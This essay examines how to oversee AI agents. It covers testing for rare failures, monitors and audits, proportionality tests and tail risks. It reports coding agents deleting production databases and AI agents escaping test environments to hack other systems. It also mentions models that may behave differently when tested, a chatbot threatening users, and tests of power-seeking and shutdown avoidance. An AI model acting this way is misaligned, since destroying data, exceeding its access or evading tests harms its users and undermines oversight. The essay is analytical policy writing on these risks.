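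Accounts of the damage differ. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway says it later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reports a recovery. Even a full recovery could not undo the time the rental businesses spent without their records.

PocketOS also depended on Railway to get its data back. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had asked about a database deleted on April 13, that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. By Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, the PocketOS deletion was not fully reversible, because the company could not restore the database by itself. A deployer should not rely on its supplier to recover deleted data if the supplier has never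 promised to do so.

A Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The owner, Grigorev, paid for faster support, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Grigorev responded by storing backups in more places, testing daily that they could be restored, and adding protection against deletion, but made no changes to the agent. These precautions also cover mistakes by people and other software. They would not help if an agent sent the database to a stranger. To reduce that risk, Grigorev would need to restrict what the agent can read and where it can send data.

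## What testing and monitoring can show about rare failures

An agent that has never deleted a database may not have met the situation in which it would. How much reassurance a clean record gives depends mostly on its length, and statisticians have a simple formula for this, the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing each time it acts, and that no action's result affects another's. The chance of n actions in a row without a failure is

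(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure.

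The utility would therefore need 300 million actions without a disaster to show that the water agent causes one less than once in 100 million actions. The table shows how the requirement grows, and its last column assumes that each trial costs 10 cents.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Time at 10,000 actions a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day | $30 |
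| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 2,500 years | $30 million |

Halving the failure rate that the regulator will tolerate doubles the testing needed. The test in the last row costs $30 million, which is more than the agent's total expected loss over twelve years, so a single utility could reasonably call it disproportionate.

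Ten years without a failure would cover 1.2 million actions, enough to show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 400,000. At that rate, the expected loss would be $50 million a month, 250 times the agent's true figure, and no one could tell from the ten-year record which figure was right.

A good agent could also fail the full test. One that averages exactly one disaster per 100 million actions would average three in 300 million. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would have to be almost thirty times safer than the test can show. A thousand utilities could collect 300 million actions in two and a half years by pooling their records, but their customers would be exposed to any disasters the agent caused during the test.

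### From aircraft software to driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would take more than a million years of testing to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

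Such targets are less extreme than they look. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even if a system met that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

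Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how far someone who starts with no other information should trust a clean record. Under their assumptions, a system that has run for a given time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. An observer who knew only that the water agent had gone ten years without a disaster would therefore give it a 50% chance of going another ten. Its true chance is almost 99%, which we know only because we made up its failure rate for the example.

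Finding and fixing faults leaves the rare ones in place, because the frequent ones appear first. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the system's record from before the repair is no evidence about that. An AI provider that replaces its model every few months has the same difficulty.

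*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars.

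The fleets have since become large enough to test part of this. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (December 2025) called 96 million miles with passengers far too few for conclusions about deaths. Cars as dangerous as the average American driver would have had about a 35% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, the chance of killing no one falls to about 5%.

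That mileage would nearly meet Kalra and Paddock's lower requirement if nobody had died. But Waymo's published comparison counts deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether anyone died. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would need about four more decades to reach 8.8 billion miles.

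The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while Waymo's cars had about three. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because even a fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

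Independent evidence points the same way. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). But the results cover limited conditions. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo acknowledges that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

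In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini still defends Kalra and Paddock's argument, provided that accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor its use changes. Waymo's record covers several years and successive software releases, so it is only indirect evidence about the version now on the road.

### Simulation and stress testing

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their pessimism, for a slow system that testers can run very fast. The water agent may qualify, since it acts only about once every four minutes. If each decision takes ten seconds in a simulator, one copy would need 95 years to make 300 million decisions, but 1,000 copies could finish in five weeks. At 10 cents a decision, the test would cost $30 million, or $30,000 each if 1,000 utilities shared it.

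The result is only as reliable as the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubt is about the software that runs the tests and the "oracle", the method for deciding whether each answer was right. If the utility's oracle recognises only half of all dangerous actions, the upper bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Even a billion clean runs can't show how the AI would act in a flood if the simulator leaves floods out.

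Stress testing concentrates on difficult situations. Suppose all the water agent's disasters happen when two sensors disagree, which they do in one action out of 10,000. The chance of a disaster when they disagree is then 1 in 10,000, so 30,000 clean trials of that situation would be enough, instead of 300 million.

Stress testing can reduce the number of tests needed, but this depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how often they arise. An engineer who overloads a bridge without breaking it can be fairly confident that it will hold a normal load. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper argues that software has no comparable scale of stress because it fails on specific and often obscure combinations of events. They therefore regarded stress testing as better for finding faults than for estimating reliability. A utility that finds no faults this way may have tested the wrong conditions.

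### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each prompt will cause bad behaviour, which gives more information per test than recording only whether it did. The paper then examines how the highest of these probabilities rises as more prompts are tested.

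An invented example shows the pattern they rely on. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Testing ten times as many prompts has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, the exponent will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase:

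| Prompts | Exponent | Chance for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer that had tested only 1,000 prompts and seen no harmful answers would still have reason to expect one at 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest results in each test, because the average prompt provides little information about the extremes.

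Researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using several Claude models and 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. When they forecast the worst result among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that modelled all the results together did so 72% of the time. The forecasting method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

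Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for events the test never produced, but it is a wide margin for a budget. If the water agent's expected loss is estimated at $200,000 a month, the true figure could be anywhere from $20,000 to $2 million. The experiments also went only about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. To stay within that range, the utility would need to estimate the agent's chance of a fatal action in about 100,000 different situations, and each estimate might take many runs.

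The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. Tests of any kind will mislead if a system behaves differently when tested.

### Layered defences and safety arguments

Another way around the limit is to add a second safeguard. Suppose the water agent proposes a fatal dose once in 10,000 actions, and an automatic check on the dose fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both happen once in 100 million actions. The utility could support each figure with 30,000 failure-free trials, for a total of 60,000, instead of the 300 million needed to test the combined rate directly.

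Butler and Finelli object that it is hard to show that different versions of a program fail independently. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran a million test cases on them. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that a case hard enough to make one version fail is probably hard for the others too.

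Even a slight correlation between the agent's failures and the dose check's failures can greatly increase the risk. If the check misses one in 100 of the agent's fatal proposals, instead of one in 10,000, the combined failure rate rises to one in a million and the expected loss to $20 million a month. For this reason, a second AI model trained on similar data would be a doubtful safeguard. A pump that cannot deliver a fatal dose is more convincing because its limit doesn't depend on interpreting the situation correctly.

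Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence in a structured safety argument, called a safety case. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with explicit claims, since no system can be dependable in every respect. The utility might claim that the agent cannot overdose the water, and support this with the pump's design, simulator results and tests of the alarms. Waymo makes such a case before it releases new software, then checks its reasoning against crash data after the release.

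A safety argument can justify more confidence than testing alone, but doubt about the argument limits that confidence. Suppose the utility's argument, if sound, shows that a disaster is impossible. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the failure rate in that case is 1 in a million, the overall rate is still 1 in 100 million. The developer's reputation doesn't remove much of that doubt. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, a developer whose last ten products all met their targets still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target on the next product, if the track record is all we know.

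### What a random audit catches

Similar arithmetic applies to monitoring. Suppose each organisation audits a random 1% of its agent's actions. The benefits office would review 1,000 decisions a month, and about ten of them would be errors. The chance that the sample contains no errors is about 1 in 23,000. At three minutes per decision, the audit would cost $2,000 a month.

If the water agent takes one fatal action, the same 1% audit has a 1% chance of including it. The utility would have to audit 95% of actions to raise that chance to 95%. The rule of three applies here too, so a 1% audit has a 95% chance of including at least one bad action only if there are about 300 of them. Random auditing therefore suits harms that an organisation can tolerate hundreds of times. An audit after the fact may also find a fatal action too late to prevent permanent harm.

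Targeted monitoring does better than random sampling if the organisation knows what to look for. If software can pick out the riskiest 1% of the water agent's actions, and 80% of fatal actions fall in that group, reviewing the group gives an 80% chance of seeing any given fatal action, compared with 1% for a random sample of the same size.

The utility can also watch for near misses. Suppose only one overdose in 10,000 gets past the other safeguards and becomes a disaster. The agent would then order an overdose about once a month, and a sensor that checks every dose would expose the problem long before a disaster was likely. This works only for disasters that near misses precede, and a hacker who takes over the agent might cause a disaster on the first attempt.

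Many of these checks don't need AI. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. Checking a chlorine limit takes only a sensor and a fixed threshold, so engineers and AI monitors can focus on problems that can't be reduced to a number.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Software can monitor every action, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its usefulness depends heavily on how common harmful actions are.

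| Per month | Claims agent | Water agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions or actions | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful ones | 1,000 | One every 10,000 months |
| Harmful ones flagged | 990 | One every 10,100 months |
| False alarms | 990 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 2 | About 1 in a million |

A clerk at the benefits office would find an error about half the time they investigate an alarm, while an engineer at the utility would investigate about 12,000 false alarms in ten years and probably never see a real one.

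The water agent's monitor could still be worth its cost. Investigating 100 alarms at five minutes each costs $333 a month, and stopping 99% of disasters would prevent $198,000 in expected losses. Even if tired engineers recognised only one real alarm in 100, the monitor would prevent about $2,000 in losses, which is more than the investigations cost. A regulator shouldn't reject a monitor just because nearly all its alarms are false.

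The cost of each false alarm matters more. If every alarm automatically shuts down the pumps, and each shutdown costs $3,000, 100 false alarms a month cost $300,000. The utility could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss dangerous actions more often. The table compares three settings and assumes that every fatal action the monitor flags is stopped.

| Fatal actions flagged | False alarms a month | Losses prevented | Net benefit if an engineer checks each alarm | Net benefit if each alarm stops the pumps |
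|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | $198,000 | $197,700 | −$102,000 |
| 90% | 10 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $97,000 |

The most sensitive setting is best if engineers check the alarms, and the middle setting is best if shutdowns are automatic. The utility could also have a sensitive monitor briefly hold an action while a slower check decides whether to stop the pumps.

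These comparisons depend on the monitor's false-alarm rate and its miss rate, and the false-alarm rate is much easier to measure. A month of normal operation provides about 10,000 harmless actions, enough for a good estimate. Real disasters are too rare to estimate the miss rate from, so the utility has to plant fake ones. Planting too few makes the estimate unreliable. In Jarmak's example, a test set contains only two defective items, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. By the rule of three, the utility would have to plant 300 dangerous actions, and the monitor would have to flag them all, to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of that kind.

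## Whether proportionality tests underweight tail risks

The utility can count its monitor's false alarms within a month, but it can only estimate how often the water agent would cause a disaster. Critics of proportionality tests argue that such estimates lead firms and regulators to spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Defenders reply that the test itself has no such bias, because the expected loss it compares with the burden of oversight includes the tail risk in full. The water agent's rare disasters add $200,000 a month to the expected loss, the same amount as the claims agent's thousand small errors.

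This defence works if the numbers are right and the person comparing them cares about the whole loss. The critics therefore have to show that the people applying the test use numbers that are too low, have reasons to ignore part of the loss, or receive cases in a way that hides part of it. There is some evidence for each, but also good evidence that people sometimes give rare disasters far too much weight.

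### Best guesses and averages

Suppose the utility's engineers think that the water agent probably causes a disaster once in 100 million actions, but admit a 10% chance that the true rate is one in a million. Their best guess is still 1 in 100 million. Their average is

0.90 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.10 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 9.2 million

This is about 11 times the best guess. It raises the expected loss from $200,000 to $2.18 million a month, and $2 million of that comes from a possibility that the engineers consider unlikely. The utility would then have to buy the elaborate simulator, which costs an extra $50,000 a month, because it would prevent another $218,000 in expected monthly losses instead of $20,000.

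| Chance that the true rate is one in a million | Average compared with the best guess | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The same | $200,000 |
| 1% | 2 times | $398,000 |
| 10% | 11 times | $2.18 million |
| 30% | 31 times | $6.14 million |

The gap between a best guess and an average grows quickly with uncertainty. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that the true rate is within a factor of ten of their best guess, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average is then about twice the best guess. If they are 95% sure only to within a factor of 100, the average is about 16 times the best guess.

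Years without a disaster only slowly narrow the gap between the engineers' average and their best guess. After ten such years, they should lower the 10% to about 3%, but their average would still be more than four times their best guess. The benefits office doesn't have this problem because it can estimate the claims agent's error rate fairly precisely from a month of decisions. Using a best guess therefore does much more harm when errors are rare than when they are common.

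Defenders of the test can fairly call this a misuse, since entering the average gives the right answer. But the mistake is easy to make, and some official forms have encouraged it. On Canada's older questionnaire, departments recorded what an impact "will likely be", which is a best guess rather than an average. The defenders' other objection, that the result depends entirely on the 10% figure and no record can confirm it, is harder to answer.

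### Why short records look too safe

Many kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, meaning that the worst events are rare but large enough to make up much of the total. As a hypothetical example, accidents might become only five times rarer with each tenfold increase in size.

| Size of accident | How often it happens | Average cost per year | Likely number in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Every year | $1 million | 10 |
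| $10 million | Every 5 years | $2 million | 2 |
| $100 million | Every 25 years | $4 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | Every 125 years | $8 million | 0 |

These accidents cost $15 million a year on average. But about 60% of decades would have no accident of the two largest sizes, and an analyst with records from only one such decade would probably estimate the cost at about $3 million a year. If the decade included the billion-dollar accident, the estimate would be more than $100 million a year. These errors cancel out over many decades, but a regulator usually has records for only one.

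The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three.

Besides the record, a careful analyst would look at near misses, how the equipment works and similar machines elsewhere, as the engineers who gave the warnings presumably did. Short records therefore mislead mainly when decision-makers give a clean history more weight than an engineer's argument.

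### Losses larger than a firm's assets

A utility may also have a financial reason to count only part of the loss. If it has $100 million in assets, it cannot pay more than that after a $2 billion disaster. Its own expected loss is therefore

10,000 × 1/100,000,000 × $100 million = $10,000 a month

instead of $200,000. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay what it owes "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses a very similar example, a power company with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. Such a company may build a plant that it shouldn't build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

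How much this matters depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the utility has to pay for any disaster it causes, however careful it was. The basic simulator costs $50,000 a month and halves the chance of a disaster, but it would save this utility only $5,000 a month. The utility would need $1 billion in assets for the simulator to pay for itself. Under a negligence rule, a utility that takes proper care owes nothing, so renting the simulator would remove its whole expected payment instead of half, and it would need only $500 million. Shavell proves that, in general, firms start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. A utility with $100 million would refuse the simulator under either rule.

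Such a utility would also have little reason to insure itself fully, because 95% of the premium for a $2 billion policy would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

The $10,000 figure probably exaggerates the problem. Managers could lose their jobs or go to prison, and many of them drink the water. A city-owned utility may also be able to raise its charges to pay for a disaster. More importantly, a regulator can count the full $2 billion regardless of the utility's assets. Limited assets are therefore a good reason not to leave the decision to the utility, but not evidence that a regulator would get it wrong. But the regulator gets much of its information from the utility, and a utility that expects to pay for the simulator has little reason to dwell on how bad a disaster could be.

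### Benefits that are hard to count

Judges and regulators don't share the utility's financial motive, but they may still have the same bias. Burbank (2015), in *Proportionality and the Social Benefits of Discovery*, warns that judges who apply Rule 26 will be tempted to give more weight to costs than to benefits, and to private interests than to public ones, because people pay more attention to those who are present than to those who are absent, and to what they can measure than to what they can't. For example, a company's lawyer can show the court an invoice for $30,000, but nobody represents the employees elsewhere whom a lawsuit might protect from discrimination.

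The same could easily happen with the water agent. Suppose repairs and lost revenue make up $300 million of the $2 billion, and the rest is illness and death, which the analyst describes in a paragraph but does not price. The spreadsheet would then show an expected loss of $30,000 a month. The basic simulator would appear to prevent $15,000 in losses at a cost of $50,000, and a hurried official would reject it.

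Some evidence suggests that government analysts count costs more fully than benefits. Burbank's essay in The Review of Litigation (2015) cites Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley's study of federal regulatory analyses. Every analysis put a dollar figure on at least some costs, but only half did so for any benefits. More than 80% gave some number for benefits, such as lives saved, so officials often had the information in a form harder to compare with the costs.

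Burbank expects the problem to be worse when judges decide case by case than when a committee writes a general rule. Even so, he decided against recommending formal cost-benefit analysis for court rules, partly because the committee lacks the information and training to do it. He does not measure how judges behave, and the psychological experiments he cites did not test judges on discovery disputes.

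People harmed by too much oversight can also be absent from the hearing, such as patients who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market. An official who concentrates on whoever is present will neglect both these people and those harmed by too little oversight, so the bias favours the company only if the company is the one in the room. That is usually the case before an accident. Afterwards, grieving families may be in the room, and the product's future users may have no one to speak for them.

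### Faults that many deployments share

Reviewing deployments one at a time can also miss part of the loss, as with the test that was worth $24,000 to one utility and $24 million to all 1,000. Rejecting a set of tests one by one within a single deployment is a similar mistake.

Shared faults add a further problem if a disaster is worse when it happens everywhere at once. Suppose the water agent can fail only through a faulty update that reaches all 1,000 utilities. If each city loses $2 billion, the expected loss is still $200 million a month. But a city whose water is poisoned normally gets tankers, engineers and hospital beds from its neighbours, and in this case the neighbours would need them too. If the lack of help doubled each city's loss, the expected loss would rise to $400 million a month. A regulator could not discover this by studying any one utility.

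Defenders can correctly reply that expected loss would give the right answer if a regulator reviewed the provider, but this requires someone with the power and data to look across deployments. Many of the tests described so far provide neither. A federal judge has only the case before the court, and Canadian departments assess one system at a time.

### Whether advance estimates of cost run high

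If regulators routinely overestimated the cost of precautions, a proportionality test would reject too many of them even with a perfect estimate of the risk. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

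The examples in Harrington and colleagues' 1999 draft show some of the reasons forecasts can overstate the cost of regulation. Before the United States set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, analysts expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to avoid this and destroyed three. Forecasters also assumed that equipment for removing sulphur dioxide from power station smoke would remove 80% to 85% of it, but it removed about 95%. The cost of AI oversight could easily be overestimated too, since the price of running a model of a given quality has been falling so fast.

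But total costs can also be lower than forecast because a rule achieved less than regulators expected. Steelmakers spent far less than forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. For rules issued by the two main federal agencies, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or per plant were too low about as often as they were too high. Harrington and colleagues therefore warn that regulators may have overestimated the benefits as well.

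Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, adds the statistical objection that counting how often forecasts exceed outcomes doesn't reveal a bias. If a rule has a 90% chance of costing $10 million and a 10% chance of costing $110 million, a forecast of $20 million is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Simpson, who worked at the Environmental Protection Agency, instead tested whether forecasts were right on average, using 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and could not reject that hypothesis, though so small a sample could miss a moderate bias. Simpson also cites a government review of 40 rules with more even results, in which officials overestimated costs 16 times and underestimated them 12 times.

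Simpson applies the argument about short records to costs. A run of rules that cost less than forecast doesn't show that regulation generally does, just as a run of safe years doesn't show that a machine is safer than feared. Critics who rely on skewed distributions in arguing about disasters should accept the same reasoning about compliance costs. The evidence that cost forecasts run high is too mixed to support much of their case, and it would apply equally to oversight of the claims agent and the water agent.

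### Over-reaction to vivid risks

The main evidence against the critics is that people often give frightening risks too much weight. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. In one experiment he describes, participants said they would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Other participants were asked about a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and the median rose only from $7 to $10.

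If a vivid accident makes voters demand action, officials may impose expensive rules that save few lives, and the public loses whatever the money would otherwise have bought. Suppose the water agent saves each utility $300,000 a month. Banning it to avoid an expected loss of $200,000 would leave the public $100,000 a month worse off. If the engineers who took over made fatal mistakes twice as often as the agent, the ban would also lead to more deaths. The $200,000 figure relies on the best guess of the agent's failure rate. Using the average of $2.18 million instead would probably justify the ban, so the critics' point about averages matters even to someone who worries mainly about over-reaction.

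Probability neglect can also lead to too little caution. Sunstein reports that people tend to treat a risk as zero once it seems small enough. In one study, participants heard that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. That chance is one in 4 million, 25 times the water agent's chance of causing a disaster with any one action. An official who sees only the agent's risk per action may dismiss it for the same reason, even though it adds up to almost a 5% chance of a disaster at each utility over 40 years.

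Rounding a tiny risk down to zero can be sensible for one person, but Sunstein argues that regulators should do better because they deal with whole populations. A risk of 1 in 500,000 would harm about 400 people if 200 million faced it.

### Described risks and experienced ones

Whether people overweight or underweight a rare event depends partly on how they learn about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this with 100 students in Israel in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Half read a description of each pair of options, including the probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked to sample their outcomes before choosing one for real money.

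One pair of options closely resembles a decision about safety. The students could lose 3 points for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking.

One reason is that the second group stopped clicking early. They typically sampled about 15 outcomes per problem, or roughly seven for each button, and across all the problems 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would suggest. Small samples make this likely. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source that produces an event 10% of the time, about 392 of them will see it fewer than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more often. But small samples only partly explain the underweighting, because later experiments found that people still underweighted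 rare events they had seen at the correct frequency.

These experiments used stakes of a few cents and "rare" outcomes with probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, so they can only suggest how an engineer would treat a risk of 1 in 10,000. Still, the pattern fits the three deployments well. An engineer at the utility who has watched the water agent run for five years without an incident may no longer think of it as dangerous. A legislator who has never seen the agent but reads about a poisoned city will imagine the disaster and may want to ban every similar system. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents disagree about vaccines for a similar reason, since parents read about rare side effects that most doctors have never seen.

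A proportionality test is therefore most likely to underweight tail risks when the people who run a system apply it themselves after a long period without an accident. Over-reaction is most likely soon after an accident, or when an official decides from a vivid description. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* adds that reminding people of real cases can correct neglect. No such reminder exists for a risk that has never happened and that nobody has described in detail.

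### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published an extreme version of the critics' argument. His "dismal theorem" about climate change shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss has no upper limit. Comparing burden with expected loss would then justify any precaution, however expensive.

In the earlier table, each larger size of accident adds twice as much to the average yearly cost as the one before, so the average would grow without limit if the pattern continued forever. Weitzman's argument concerns the value of money to people who have become very poor. In a common economic model, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when someone's income falls to a tenth. If each further tenfold fall in the world's income were only 50 times less likely than the last, each would add twice as much as the one before to the average value of an extra dollar.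 Weitzman showed that when people have to learn from limited data how variable the future is, the probability of increasingly bad outcomes falls too slowly to offset their severity. Taken literally, his theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to make the future slightly safer.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes has to shrink slowly enough as they become more severe, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as income approaches zero. If that value has a ceiling, the average is finite. Nordhaus pointed out that societies don't pay unlimited amounts to remove tiny risks of extinction. He also argued that a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to change course as they learned more.

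Nordhaus's reply seems right about the literal conclusion, and Weitzman didn't recommend spending everything. But if the loss is capped, the result depends heavily on the cap. In the earlier example, the average yearly cost is $15 million if the worst accident costs $1 billion, $31 million if it costs $10 billion and $63 million if it costs $100 billion. An ordinary record would not show which cap is right.

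The theorem has little bearing on the water agent, which can poison at most one city. It matters more for general-purpose models that might help someone cause harm on a much larger scale, because experts disagree about how bad the worst case could be. An analyst who sets a ceiling on the harm from such a model should state that this choice is the most important one in the calculation.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

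In AI policy, the argument about tail risks has mostly concerned how much evidence a government needs before it acts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, writing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that year that policies that commit a government heavily should rest on strong evidence of risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, saying that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them.

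Casper and colleagues argued in February 2025 that a high standard of evidence systematically neglects some risks. Researchers can measure a model's openly offensive statements more easily than its subtle prejudices, and they can't observe a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Companies also control much of the evidence. When its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Casper and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

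Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because rules about registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures of this kind.

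This argument is persuasive for the cheapest measures. Registering a model costs its developer very little, and a government that doesn't know which models exist can't study them. But the list also includes risk assessments by independent outsiders, which can cost far more. The paper's answer is that the largest developers have already promised to take some of the more burdensome steps, but that doesn't show that a small firm could afford them. The costs of process rules can also add up, as they did with quality-assurance requirements for nuclear power stations, so these rules should have to pass the same comparison as any other test.

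A government that refuses to act without direct evidence in effect counts every unobserved risk as zero, which is too low for a tail risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the alternative, estimating the risk without such evidence, has no firm basis either. Changing the engineers' estimate from 10% to 1% or 30% moves the water agent's expected loss from $2.18 million to $398,000 or $6.14 million, and nobody can check which is correct. Supporters of strong evidence and supporters of early action can still agree that it would be worth paying to find out more. Many people who want evidence first now support testing before release, public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers.

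### The escapes of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In OpenAI's case, these included Hugging Face's systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

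These incidents support Casper and colleagues on one point. In early 2025, an official who demanded a real case of an agent breaking out and attacking another company could have dismissed the risk as hypothetical, but a year and a half later there was such a case. Governments know about the escapes largely because the companies disclosed them, which suggests that reporting duties are worth having.

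The incidents are much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. Breaking into a company's computers is very different from poisoning a city, and two companies' disclosures don't show how many tests ended without an escape. It is also hard to tell a sensible reaction from an excessive one, because a large but justified change of mind after a single event could look like panic from outside. Suppose an official had thought there was a 10% chance that such escapes would happen about once a year, and a 90% chance that they would happen about once a century. After seeing at least one within a year, the official should raise the 10% to about 88%.

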